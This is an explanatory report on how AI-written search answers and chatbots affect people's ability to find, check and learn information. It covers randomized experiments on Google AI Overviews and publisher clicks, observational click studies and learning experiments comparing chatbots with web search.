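# How AI answers and AI-run document systems affect people's ability to find information

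## What finding information involves, and where AI now stands in the way or helps

Information seeking is what a person does to get from a question to an answer they can rely on. For most of the web's history, people have done this with search engines, which return a ranked list of links and leave the reading to the user. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have increasingly asked AI systems that write an answer for them. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, calls these systems "answer engines". Google offers two. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries shown on its results page, usually above the links. They launched in May 2024 and had over two billion monthly users by mid-2025. AI Mode is a conversational search page that answers in text instead of a list of links and takes follow-up questions.

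AI systems have also begun to edit and reorganize the company wikis, notes and reports where people keep answers. Whether all this makes people worse at finding, checking and keeping information is disputed. Negreiro's *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, a European Parliament briefing from December 2025, reports experts' warnings of dependency and weaker cognitive skills. Google, by contrast, says in *AI features and your website* that its AI features lead people to pages they might otherwise have missed.

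### One question, asked twice

Suppose that a woman takes sertraline, a common antidepressant, and has a headache. There is ibuprofen in the cupboard. Are the two safe together?

A search engine gives a reader a list of links, and what she learns depends on which one she opens. *What sertraline is for*, a page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), lists ibuprofen among the medicines that "may not mix well" with sertraline. An older NHS page, *Cautions with other medicines* for sertraline, doesn't mention ibuprofen and only asks readers to tell a doctor or pharmacist about anything else they take. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* for ibuprofen, also older, does name sertraline. Two people with the same question could therefore have found different answers on the NHS website.

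She might instead open Patient.info's *Can I take Sertraline and Ibuprofen together?*, which advises that paracetamol is usually safer, and that anyone whose doctor confirms they need both drugs should take them with food. She could check this with the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator. It explains that combining SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes sertraline, with NSAIDs, the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, significantly raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. The risk is higher still for elderly people and people who have had peptic ulcers. She would then know the reason for the advice and whether she is in one of the higher-risk groups.

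If she asks an AI system the same question, she gets a paragraph with a few links beside it. When the paragraph is right, she has what she needs in seconds. She may even be better off than with the list, because the system can combine a sertraline page and an ibuprofen page, so she doesn't risk opening the wrong one. She may also stop reading after the paragraph.

Finding something takes four steps: knowing that it might exist, locating it, opening it and checking it. People forget the first step, but someone who has never heard that painkillers and antidepressants can interact will take the tablet without searching. Locating means getting from the suspicion to a particular page, opening means reading the relevant sentence in context, and checking means looking at the page's date and author and comparing it with another source. Librarians divide the work differently, into five tasks that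 the Society of American Archivists' *library reference model* entry lists as find, identify, select, obtain and explore. "Explore" comes closest to discovering that something exists. Checking is missing, perhaps because people don't expect a catalogue to show whether a book is reliable.

An AI answer helps most with knowing and locating. It also makes opening the source optional, although checking usually depends on it. In its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google acknowledges that the overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to click the supporting links, look in more than one place and phrase the question in several ways. Users cannot switch the overviews off, but after a search they can choose a filter that shows only plain links.

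Someone who has an answer may also be unable to find it again. If a pharmacist asks the woman next week where she read about the bleeding risk, she can use the address of a page she opened, but the AI paragraph may not appear again. Google says that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so their answers and links vary, and that for many searches no overview appears. She can be right about ibuprofen and have no way to show it. The same is true of someone who reads only the two lines under a search result, while an AI user who follows a link to the source can return to it and show it just as a searcher can.

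### How a search engine and an AI answer work

Google divides search into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving results. Crawling comes first because the web has no central register of pages. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for a search index, an archive or an AI system. Google's crawler revisits pages, follows the links on them to new ones, and reads lists of pages that website owners submit. It does not reach pages behind a login.

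To index a page, Google's software analyzes its text, images and video. The software groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative one from each group and may store the result in the index, a database that Google says holds hundreds of billions of web pages and other items. When somebody types a query, the software finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Google doesn't guarantee that a page will go through any of these stages, so even a correct, useful, public page may never appear in the results.

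An AI Overview draws on the same index through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and then writes an answer from them. Google describes the procedure in *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*. A language model generates several related searches from the user's question, which Google calls "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might cover the best herbicides, weeding without chemicals and prevention. The ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for these searches, and the AI system writes a response from their content, with links to supporting pages.

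An AI system can use fan-out to help people discover that something exists. The woman asked only about ibuprofen, but a system that also searched for painkillers compatible with SSRIs could tell her about paracetamol. A chatbot that answers without retrieval might tell her the same, but it would rely only on patterns learned in training, so she would have no source page to open.

Retrieval ties an answer to real pages, but the answer can still be wrong. Ranking may bring up an outdated page, such as the older one on sertraline. The model may misstate a good page, or attach a link to a sentence that the linked page does not support. A reader who opens two conflicting sources from a list of links will notice that they disagree, but a single written answer may present one conclusion without mentioning the disagreement.

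### What keeps a source findable

However people reach web pages, someone has to keep publishing them. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the internet standard for these files, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". To be certain of keeping a crawler out, an owner needs a password or some other technical barrier.

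Website owners also care whether people visit. Referral traffic is the visits a website receives from links on other sites, such as search engines. Communications of the ACM explains that publishers turn those visits into advertising income and subscriptions. An organic click is a click on an unpaid search result that leads to another website. A zero-click search is one after which the user clicks no link. If the woman reads the AI paragraph and puts her phone away, her search was a zero-click search, and the websites whose work went into the answer got no visit. That matters little to the tax-funded NHS but a good deal to a site that depends on advertising.

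Readers can also lose access to a page that nobody decided to withdraw. Link rot is when a web address stops leading to any page, and content drift is when the address still works but what it shows has changed. Drift is harder to notice, as *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) points out, because a dead link produces an error message, while a reader who lands on a changed page has no means of telling that it has changed. For example, an NHS address worded as if for common questions about sertraline now opens the general page on the drug.

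In such a case, a reader needs provenance, the record of where a statement came from and what people or programs have done to it since. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) describes how provenance helps people judge quality, reliability and trustworthiness. A short note can provide it. At the foot of *Taking sertraline with other medicines*, a page from the Irish health service (HSE), a note credits the NHS with the text and the HSE with adapting it for Ireland, and gives the dates of the last review (3 July 2024) and the next. From that note a reader can tell that the Irish and British pages are not independent, although an AI answer that linked to both would look as if it had two sources.

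Organizations have the same problem with their own knowledge. Institutional memory is what an organization knows through its people, records and routines, including the reasons for past decisions. For example, a hospital's handbook might include a rule about painkillers for patients on antidepressants. The reason for the rule, such as one patient's bleed eleven years ago, may survive only in old minutes and a senior pharmacist's memory. Consolidation, the rewriting of many notes or records into fewer, more general ones, could keep the rule but omit the reason for it.

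### The older worry about memory

People worried about how search engines affect memory well before AI wrote answers. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for the way people such as spouses or coworkers divide up what there is to know. Instead of remembering a fact that someone else holds, "You just have to remember who knows it," as Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* explains. Wegner thought that the internet had become another partner in this arrangement, and that people end up trusting it.

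Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google effects on memory*, tested the idea in four experiments and reported two main results. People who faced hard questions were quicker to think of computers, and people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of the information itself and more about where to find it. For the second result, the researchers had participants type trivia statements into a computer, then compared their memory for statements they expected the computer to save with their memory for those they expected it to erase. This test did not use the internet, as The Psychologist observed at the time, and notebooks or friends might have produced the same effect.

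The two results have fared very differently since. The result about thinking of computers came from a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word while trying to ignore its meaning. Participants answered 16 easy or 16 hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then pressed a key to identify the color of each word they saw while holding a six-digit number in memory. In 2011 they responded more slowly to words like "Google" than to neutral words, especially after hard questions, as if thinking about looking things up had interfered with the task.

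Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment for a 2018 project on 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as failed: the p-value was 0.26 in the first round and 0.45 with both rounds pooled, against a usual threshold of 0.05. Sparrow objected that the team had shown the six-digit number once per block instead of before every word, had repeated words, and had used computer terms from 2006, when the original experiment ran. (Netscape and Altavista were on the original list.)

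Hesselmann (2020) addressed those objections in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*. He showed a number before every word, used each word only once, and had 31 other people confirm that his new German computer terms made them think of the internet. After hard questions, his participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to general ones, so the computer words did not slow them down. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. Hesselmann departed from his registered plan by excluding everyone over 44, which cut the sample from 117 to 89. Even so, there seems to be little support left for the effect.

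The finding about saved information has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it in two experiments, the second using ten trivia topics. The effect appeared when a practice round had shown participants that the computer saved reliably, but not when it had shown that saving was unreliable. Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, also found lower recall of information that people expected to keep, but the study had only 20 participants, so it adds little evidence.

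Related experiments study cognitive offloading, the use of tools or surroundings to lighten mental work. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people copied patterns and could either memorize the pattern or keep looking back at it. Looking back made copying faster but weakened their memory of the pattern. The results were more mixed when participants knew a memory test was coming. Part of the effect may come from people deciding how much effort to make. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* describes work by Kelly and Risko in which people spent time studying when they expected to have no external store, and relied on the store when they expected to have one. Offloading can also help memory, since saving one file before studying another can improve memory for the second.

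This evidence shows that people choose not to memorize what they trust something else to store, not that search engines damage memory in general. That choice is sensible as long as the information remains available, just as a husband can rely on his wife to remember birthdays as long as she is there to ask.

### Person, source and record

A search for information can therefore fail because of the person, the source or the record, even when the other two are sound. The woman may remember exactly where she read about ibuprofen but find that the page has changed. She may also never think to look for a page that is still intact.

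If relying on AI answers weakens a person's own abilities, they will search less well, or understand and remember less, than they otherwise would. Only a comparison between people can show this. The best design randomly assigns who uses the tool, then tests everyone without it. A survey of heavy users cannot separate the effects of AI use from differences that existed beforehand.

Information can be lost at its source when a website loses visitors, contributors or income and publishes less, or when its owners block crawlers, which also stops archives from saving it. The evidence for this kind of loss comes from counts of visits, new articles and blocked crawlers over time. Anyone using these counts has to work out how much of a decline began before AI answers arrived, and a fall in visits doesn't necessarily mean the site is publishing less.

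When an edit removes a dose, a date or the reason for a rule, the loss is easy to miss because the document still opens and reads well. Someone has to compare the old and new versions to see which questions a reader can still answer from the new one. Neither memory tests nor traffic figures will reveal the loss.

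## An experiment that hid Google's AI summaries from users

Traffic figures alone can't show whether AI Overviews caused the drop in publishers' traffic, as publishers often claim. Business Insider's traffic from organic search fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews launched in May 2024, more than two thirds of the way through that period. ChatGPT also came out during those three years, and Google kept changing how it ranks pages, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

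Comparing searches that show an AI overview with searches that don't is no more reliable, because Google chooses which searches get one. Someone who types "reddit" wants to visit Reddit and will click through to it regardless of what else is on the page. Someone who asks for the date of the next full moon might not have clicked on anything even before overviews existed.

To settle the question, researchers need two groups of similar people who search during the same weeks and differ only in whether they see overviews. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups will have similar habits and interests on average, and overviews will be the only likely cause of a large difference in clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*.

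### How the experiment worked

Because Saharsh Agarwal, of the Indian School of Business, and Ananya Sen, of Carnegie Mellon University, could not alter Google's own systems, they built an extension for the Chrome browser that recorded participants' searches and clicks and could change the results page on their screens. In January 2026 they recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer as their only browser. The extension checked their last 20 days of browsing to exclude people who used the computer for little besides surveys. According to the marketing trade publication PPC Land, 1,065 of the 3,710 people who began the screening entered the study. The researchers removed 19 who worked for Google rating search results.

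The extension then assigned each participant at random to one of three conditions for two weeks. The 396 people in the control group saw Google's ordinary results page, with an overview whenever Google supplied one. For another 374, the extension deleted every overview and moved the remaining results up. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode for every search.

The deletion was hard to spot. In a survey at the end, more than 95% of the control group and the group without overviews said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. That matters because participants who realized what was missing might have guessed the study's purpose and behaved differently.

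Agarwal and Sen publicly registered their study, as *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the day before recruitment began. The registration lists the main outcomes as clicks, scrolling, time on the results page and time on the pages people opened. Listing outcomes in advance makes it harder for researchers to try many and report only the striking ones. Agarwal and Sen had hoped for about 1,500 participants and fell well short, but their pilot work suggested that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

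### Ten clicks in every hundred searches

Google supplied an overview for about 42% of the searches in the study. The extension could tell when it had done so even if it then deleted the overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. Their April 2026 draft gives these averages for organic clicks per search:

| | Control group (overviews shown) | Overviews hidden |
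|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On searches that trigger an overview, showing it reduced clicks to websites by 0.23 per search, or 38% of the 0.61 clicks they would otherwise have had. The bottom row, which covers searches where the extension changed nothing, is a check on the method. If people in one group had simply been more inclined to click, they would have clicked more on these searches too, but the gap was 0.03, which is small enough to be due to chance.

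Out of every 100 ordinary searches, about 42 trigger an overview. Each overview reduces clicks to websites by an average of 0.23, so websites lose about 10 of the roughly 62 clicks they would otherwise have received. The loss is therefore about 16% across all searches, compared with 38% on searches where an overview appears. If Google showed overviews on more searches and people kept reacting the same way, the overall loss would rise toward 38%.

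Zero-click searches also became more common. When an overview appeared, 72% of searches ended without an organic click, compared with 54% when the extension hid it, an increase of a third. Even when people saw only links, they left more than half of these searches without visiting a website.

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and the results barely changed. The abstract of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, which Agarwal (2026) presented, reports that organic clicks fell by 39.8% and zero-click searches rose by 34.5%. Clicks on ads did not change, but there were so few that the researchers could have missed a small effect.

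Results from after the two weeks give some further support. Sen told Seufert in an interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60% of participants kept the extension, and that the researchers then switched which group had the overviews hidden. Organic clicks were again higher when the extension hid the overviews. A separate experiment seems to have had a similar result. In *Examining New Research*, Lazuk (2026) discusses an August 2026 paper by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*.

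### Why the top of the page matters

More than 80% of the overviews appeared at the top of the page, above every link, and these caused nearly all of the drop in clicks. People made 0.32 organic clicks per search when an overview was in that position and 0.60 when it was hidden. Hiding an overview that appeared lower down made almost no difference (0.68 clicks against 0.69). The first organic result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12 when an overview appeared above it.

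Google chose where each overview appeared rather than placing it at random, and it may put overviews lower on the kinds of search where people were going to click anyway. Moving overviews down the page may also protect websites, but Agarwal and Sen point out that only an experiment that moved the same overview up and down could separate the two explanations.

The loss of clicks also varied with the type of search and the user. PPC Land reports that in the June revision, hiding overviews added 0.26 clicks per search when people wanted information. When people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, though they had fewer such searches to analyze. Overviews reduced clicks more among participants over 37 (by about 0.32 per search) than among younger ones (0.18). The reduction was also larger among people who had said they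 were comfortable with AI tools than among those who had not.

Agarwal and Sen report that the links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks, too few to make up for the loss. This is one reason they doubt that letting publishers opt out would bring their visitors back. The share may be much higher for individual sites. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a website that withdrew from Google's AI features to estimate how many clicks they had been sending it. That estimate covers only one site and includes clicks from AI Mode.

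### Whether anyone missed the overviews

The lost clicks might be justified if overviews make searching much easier, so the researchers asked participants at the end to rate three things from one to five: their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. Both groups gave average ratings of about four on all three, so people without overviews did not think information was any harder to find.

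Agarwal's explanation is that people use what is in front of them. They read an overview and stop if there is one at the top, but otherwise they open a link and are just as happy. He also told Seufert that the survey may have missed small gains in convenience, because people answered after two weeks and may not have remembered occasionally saving a few seconds.

The question has become important in competition policy. In September 2025 a US judge, Amit Mehta, refused to make Google let publishers withhold their work from its AI services, citing a lack of evidence. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment now provides that evidence, and concludes in her headline that overviews "Give Users Nothing". That conclusion is too strong, because the survey shows only that people did not report a benefit. They could have saved time, or learned something they would have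 missed, without rating Google any higher two weeks later. Agarwal and Sen write that their study does not establish an antitrust violation.

The experiment leaves an even larger gap on whether people are getting worse at finding things. It didn't test what participants knew at the end of the fortnight, whether they could search well without help, or whether the answers they accepted were correct. Suppose the woman with the sertraline and the headache was in the control group. She reads in an overview that paracetamol is the safer choice and closes the browser. The extension records a zero-click search, just as it would if the overview had told her that ibuprofen was fine. A click wouldn't prove that she checked the answer either, since she might read only the first line of the page. But overviews clearly make people less likely to open a source.

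The participants were also paid volunteers in one country, using one browser on desktop computers for two weeks. The effect could be larger on phones, where an overview fills more of the screen. Over a longer period, people might learn to scroll past overviews or come to rely on them more.

### The people sent to AI Mode

Participants reacted much more strongly to AI Mode. Many uninstalled the extension, and some added another that forces Google to show plain links. Those who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, so the rate per question was probably even lower.

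These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison of people with and without overviews. The experiment randomly assigned people to start in AI Mode but didn't control who stayed. Those who most wanted to visit websites may have left first, in which case the people remaining would click less than a typical user. Agarwal and Sen call the results exploratory for this reason.

Participants who stayed in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction 2.9 on average, more than a full point below the control group, and they also found information less easily. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left already, so the average for everyone sent there would have been lower. But these participants had no choice about using AI Mode, and got a conversation even when they only wanted to reach a site whose name they knew. People who choose it for a complicated question may like it much better.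 The low scores also show that the survey could detect a large change in people's experience, which makes the identical ratings with and without overviews more believable.

### Google's claim that the remaining clicks are better

Google disputes the idea that overviews harm websites. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, writes in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that their average quality had risen. She defines a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly go back to the results. In an April 2026 interview, which Search Engine Land summarizes in *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that overviews mostly remove visits in which someone checks a fact and leaves at once. She argued that people who want to read an article for five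 minutes still do.

If overviews mainly prevent hasty visits, the group without overviews should have made more of those visits. For the June revision, Agarwal and Sen compared how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything else there, and how long they stayed. According to PPC Land, none of the three measures differed meaningfully between the groups. On searches that triggered an overview, the overview would have prevented about two in five of the clicks made by the group without overviews. If most of those clicks had been hasty, the difference should have been easy to see.

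Google may be measuring something else. Sen told Seufert that the extension could not track whether people went on to buy something, and that Google has far more data, so it might find a difference among particular kinds of user. But Reid's article contains no figures, so outsiders can't check her claim.

Reid's claim about total clicks and the experiment's result could both be true. If people search more, total clicks can hold steady while each search produces fewer. Reid does say that overviews lead people to search more, but the experiment did not detect such an effect. The control group, which saw overviews, averaged 98 searches per person over the two weeks. People without overviews made about five fewer, a difference that could easily be chance, though the margin of error is wide enough that hiding overviews could have reduced searching by as much as a fifth. The evidence that overviews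 reduce clicks is stronger. On searches that triggered an overview, the control group averaged 16 organic clicks per person over the two weeks, and people without overviews made between seven and eight more. These totals already include any change in how often people searched.

Google has since started giving website owners figures for clicks from its AI features. It says half of the sites that appear in those features daily get a higher click rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked several websites and found that most of them didn't, though he adds that they aren't a fair sample. The new figures can't show how many visits a site would have had without AI features, so they don't replace an experiment.

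### Estimates that don't use random assignment

Several better-known figures come from observing ordinary searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

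Google said the Pew study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The study does have weaknesses. Pew's researchers did not see the pages that people had seen, so they ran the same searches again in April and assumed the results were similar. The searches that produced a summary also differed in length from those that didn't, since 53% of searches with ten or more words produced one, compared with only 8% of searches with one or two words. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a later paper on the same data, states that it can't support causal claims.

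Agarwal and Sen's table helps show how much this matters. Pew's method is equivalent to comparing the figures in the first column, where people clicked 40% less on searches with an overview (0.38 against 0.63). The second column shows that when overviews were hidden, the same two groups of searches differed only slightly (0.61 against 0.66). So in this sample, Pew's method gives close to the right answer. Pew's own finding of a fall of nearly half may not be far off either, although nobody could have known that without an experiment.

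A larger estimate comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for tracking search rankings. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, compared 150,000 search terms that showed an overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that did not. He measured the top result's click-through rate, the share of its appearances that led to a click. For the terms without overviews, this rate fell from 7.6% in December 2023 to 3.9% in December 2025. If the rate for the terms with overviews had declined at the same pace, it would have fallen from 7.3% to 3.7%. It actually fell to 1.6%, which is 58% lower than 3.7%.

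This is better than a before-and-after comparison because Law subtracts the decline that happened anyway. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to Wikipedia. In Law's data, the top result lost about half its click rate even where no overview appeared. But Law's method still assumes that both sets of terms would have declined equally without overviews. Google may favor overviews for the questions that people were already taking to ChatGPT, in which case some of the 58% has another cause.

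The estimate also covers only the top result, so the closest figure from the experiment is the drop from 0.23 to 0.12 clicks, or about 48%, for the first result below an overview at the top of the page. That is not very far from the estimate, and it is a better comparison than the experiment's 38%.

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reports in *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) that across 53 brands, the organic click-through rate on searches with an overview fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then rose to 2.4% by February 2026. That recovery covers only two months, and the agency labeled searches in every month by whether they showed an overview in the latest snapshot, so some of the early "overview" searches may not have had one at the time.

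A click-through rate can also change when the number of visits doesn't. In October 2025, pages that overviews cited got about 400,000 clicks, almost the same as in September, but their rate halved because they appeared in twice as many results. Likewise, a rise in the rate doesn't show that overviews have stopped diverting readers. Agarwal and Sen collected their data in January and early February 2026, while the rate in Seer's data was recovering, and still found a fall of 38%.

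Both companies have something to sell, since Law invites readers to use Ahrefs to find out where overviews affect their rankings, and Seer advises businesses to invest in getting cited. Their methods, which both explain in some detail, therefore deserve a close look, and the experiment deserves more weight where its results differ from theirs.

### What people stop searching for when they adopt a chatbot

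These studies all concern people who still use Google, but some people ask a chatbot instead and never see a results page. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,041 US desktop users who took up ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard between December 2022 and December 2023. It counted people as adopters once they had visited a chatbot at least once a week for three consecutive weeks.

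The researchers compared people who had started using a chatbot with people who would start later, because adopters differ from people who never use one. They also accounted for each person's visits to email, shopping and news sites, in case someone was spending more or less time online overall.

For about five months, chatbot adopters searched as much as before. After that, they made 21.7% fewer searches, or about seven fewer a week from an average of 33, UCLA Anderson Review reports. The researchers suggest that people needed the time to learn what a chatbot was good for. Searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply as people asked the chatbot instead, while searches for just a website's name held steady.

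The change did not significantly reduce visits to the 500 most popular sites, but it cut traffic to about 4.5 million of the least visited ones by 41.8%. People rarely type the name of a small specialist site, because they usually learn that it exists by searching for something else.

These people chose when to start using a chatbot rather than being assigned a time at random, so the evidence is weaker than Agarwal and Sen's. A student might start using ChatGPT in the same month as a new course and search differently because of the course. The estimates are also less precise for later months after adoption, because few people had been using a chatbot for that long. The free version of ChatGPT could not search the web or link to sources in 2023, so its users had to go elsewhere to check an answer. The records include visits to chatbots but not what people typed there, so it is unclear whether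 they learned as much from the answers as they would have from the pages they no longer opened.

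## Experiments on learning from a chatbot and learning from web links

In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants to study learning, which click records can't show. They concluded that people who learn from AI summaries risk developing shallower knowledge than people who learn from web links, even when the summaries and links contain the same facts.

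### Advice for a friend

In the first experiment, Shiri Melumad, of the University of Pennsylvania, and Jin Ho Yun, of New Mexico State University, asked 1,104 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They randomly assigned each participant to research this with either Google or ChatGPT and then write the advice. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes this experiment and the next three.

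To judge how deep the knowledge was, Melumad and Yun asked participants how much they had learned, how much thought they had put into the advice and how much it felt like their own. They also used software to compare the texts and had other people rate the advice. People who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and writing, reported learning fewer new things and felt less ownership of what they wrote. Their advice was shorter and more similar from person to person, and readers were less likely to adopt it.

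Each of these measures could mislead by itself. Someone who reads six websites may feel that she learned more simply because it took longer. Short advice may come from a writer who knows a lot but makes little effort, since, as Hedrih points out, participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The readers' ratings are stronger evidence because they don't rely on the writers' opinion of themselves, though readers can also be persuaded by bad advice. The experiments did not test participants on facts they might have learned, such as when to plant tomatoes.

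The abstract and Hedrih's account give the direction of these differences but not their size. In experiments with a thousand or more people, even a difference too small to notice in daily life can be statistically significant. So the evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence that it is large.

### The same facts in two formats

Google and ChatGPT may also give people different information. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, objects that an effect like this could come from differences in the sources each tool finds. He writes that he skips low-quality articles when he uses Google, but that Perplexity, an AI search tool, does not skip them.

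Melumad and Yun's second experiment deals with that objection. They gave 1,979 people the same gardening task but allowed each only one query, which didn't run a real search. Whatever participants typed, they received the same prepared information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Those who read the summary still came away with shallower knowledge. According to Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*, independent evaluators found advice from ChatGPT users less persuasive even when the underlying facts were identical. In ordinary use, differences between sources may add to the effect, or reduce it when a searcher picks bad pages, but they can't be the whole explanation.

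In the third experiment, all participants used Google to research how to lead a healthier life, but some saw ordinary results and others saw an AI Overview. The pattern was the same, so it doesn't seem to depend on what people expect of ChatGPT as a product.

Melumad and Yun's explanation is that much of the learning comes from finding and combining sources. Suppose one gardening page recommends starting tomatoes indoors in March and another warns against planting them out before the last frost. A reader who opens both has to work out that these are two stages of one job, and by then she understands why the timing matters. An AI summary might tell her to start the seeds indoors and move the plants out after the last frost, which gives her the same two facts already fitted together. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that fits this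 explanation. Students who used a language model for a scientific question put in less mental effort than students who used a search engine, and their work had less depth.

The experiments support this explanation but don't quite prove it. People with links also spent longer on the task, so they may have learned more because of the extra time, not because they chose and combined information themselves. Researchers would have to hold reading time constant to separate the two effects. If a summary teaches nearly as much per minute, the loss matters less, because a person who wants to know more can keep reading.

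People also don't always need depth. The woman with the headache wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen tonight, and it would be odd to fault an AI answer for not making her well informed about antidepressants. But a friend who has to advise her needs to know enough to answer her next question.

### Links that most people ignored

In another of the experiments, with roughly 800 participants, some people used a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links along with its answers. Only about one in four clicked on even one link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used standard Google. Melumad argues in an essay on ScienceAlert that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to explore the original sources.

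This result is consistent with how people behave when they search for their own purposes, since they seldom click the links inside AI Overviews. It is arguably more informative, because these participants had been asked to learn about a subject and had nothing else to do. The links may still help people who open them. Three quarters of the group never opened one, so the average is weak evidence about the quarter who did. Comparing the people who clicked with those who didn't would not help much, because the people who clicked were probably more curious to begin with.

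Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on the research for Science News Explores, doesn't think people need to give up language models. He thinks they could get some of the benefit of a web search by following the links or checking the facts, but that the experiments show people don't naturally use these tools as well as they could.

### A smaller study that found no difference

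In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) set out to test learning with less reliance on participants' self-reports. With two colleagues, they preregistered the hypotheses that people who used a chatbot would come up with fewer new arguments on a debated topic, and reason about it less critically, than people who used a search engine.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and randomly assigned each one a statement and a tool. The statements were that bottled water should be banned, that social media is good for society, that more people should become vegetarian, and that students should have to wear school uniforms. The tools were a plain search engine and a chatbot running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Participants listed arguments for and against the statement, used the tool for as long as they liked, then listed arguments again and explained their own position in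 two to five sentences.

The researchers counted the arguments that appeared only in the second list. They scored the explanation from zero to four, with up to two points for coherence and two for the range of perspectives. For the 194 people in the analysis, the averages were nearly the same:

| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Critical reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
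| How much people felt they had learned (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time with the tool (seconds) | 329 | 479 |

The results supported neither hypothesis. People who began with strong opinions did somewhat worse on both main measures, whichever tool they used. The researchers suggest that what people bring to such a topic may matter more than where they read about it, though they treat this as an idea for later studies.

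Yu and Karatoprak Ersen had planned to subtract the number of arguments in each participant's first list from the number in the second. Most participants didn't repeat what they had already written, so the difference meant little, and the researchers instead counted the arguments in the second list that weren't in the first. The change is sensible, and they disclose it, but a participant who thought of the cost of school uniforms only on the second attempt gets credit for learning something she may have known for years. GPT-5 mini, the same model that powered the chatbot, did most of the scoring, though one of the researchers recoded 20 responses for each measure by hand and agreed with its scores almost completely.

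### How far the two studies conflict

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study of 194 people could miss an effect that a study of 1,979 would find. They planned it to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average), which required 202 people. They could easily have missed a difference half as large.

Their published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for new arguments that runs from about 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to about 0.8 more, and one for critical reasoning that runs from about 0.3 points lower to 0.2 higher. Chatbot users are therefore very unlikely to have learned only half as many new arguments as search users, but they could have learned a tenth fewer. If Melumad and Yun's effect is small, the two sets of results are compatible.

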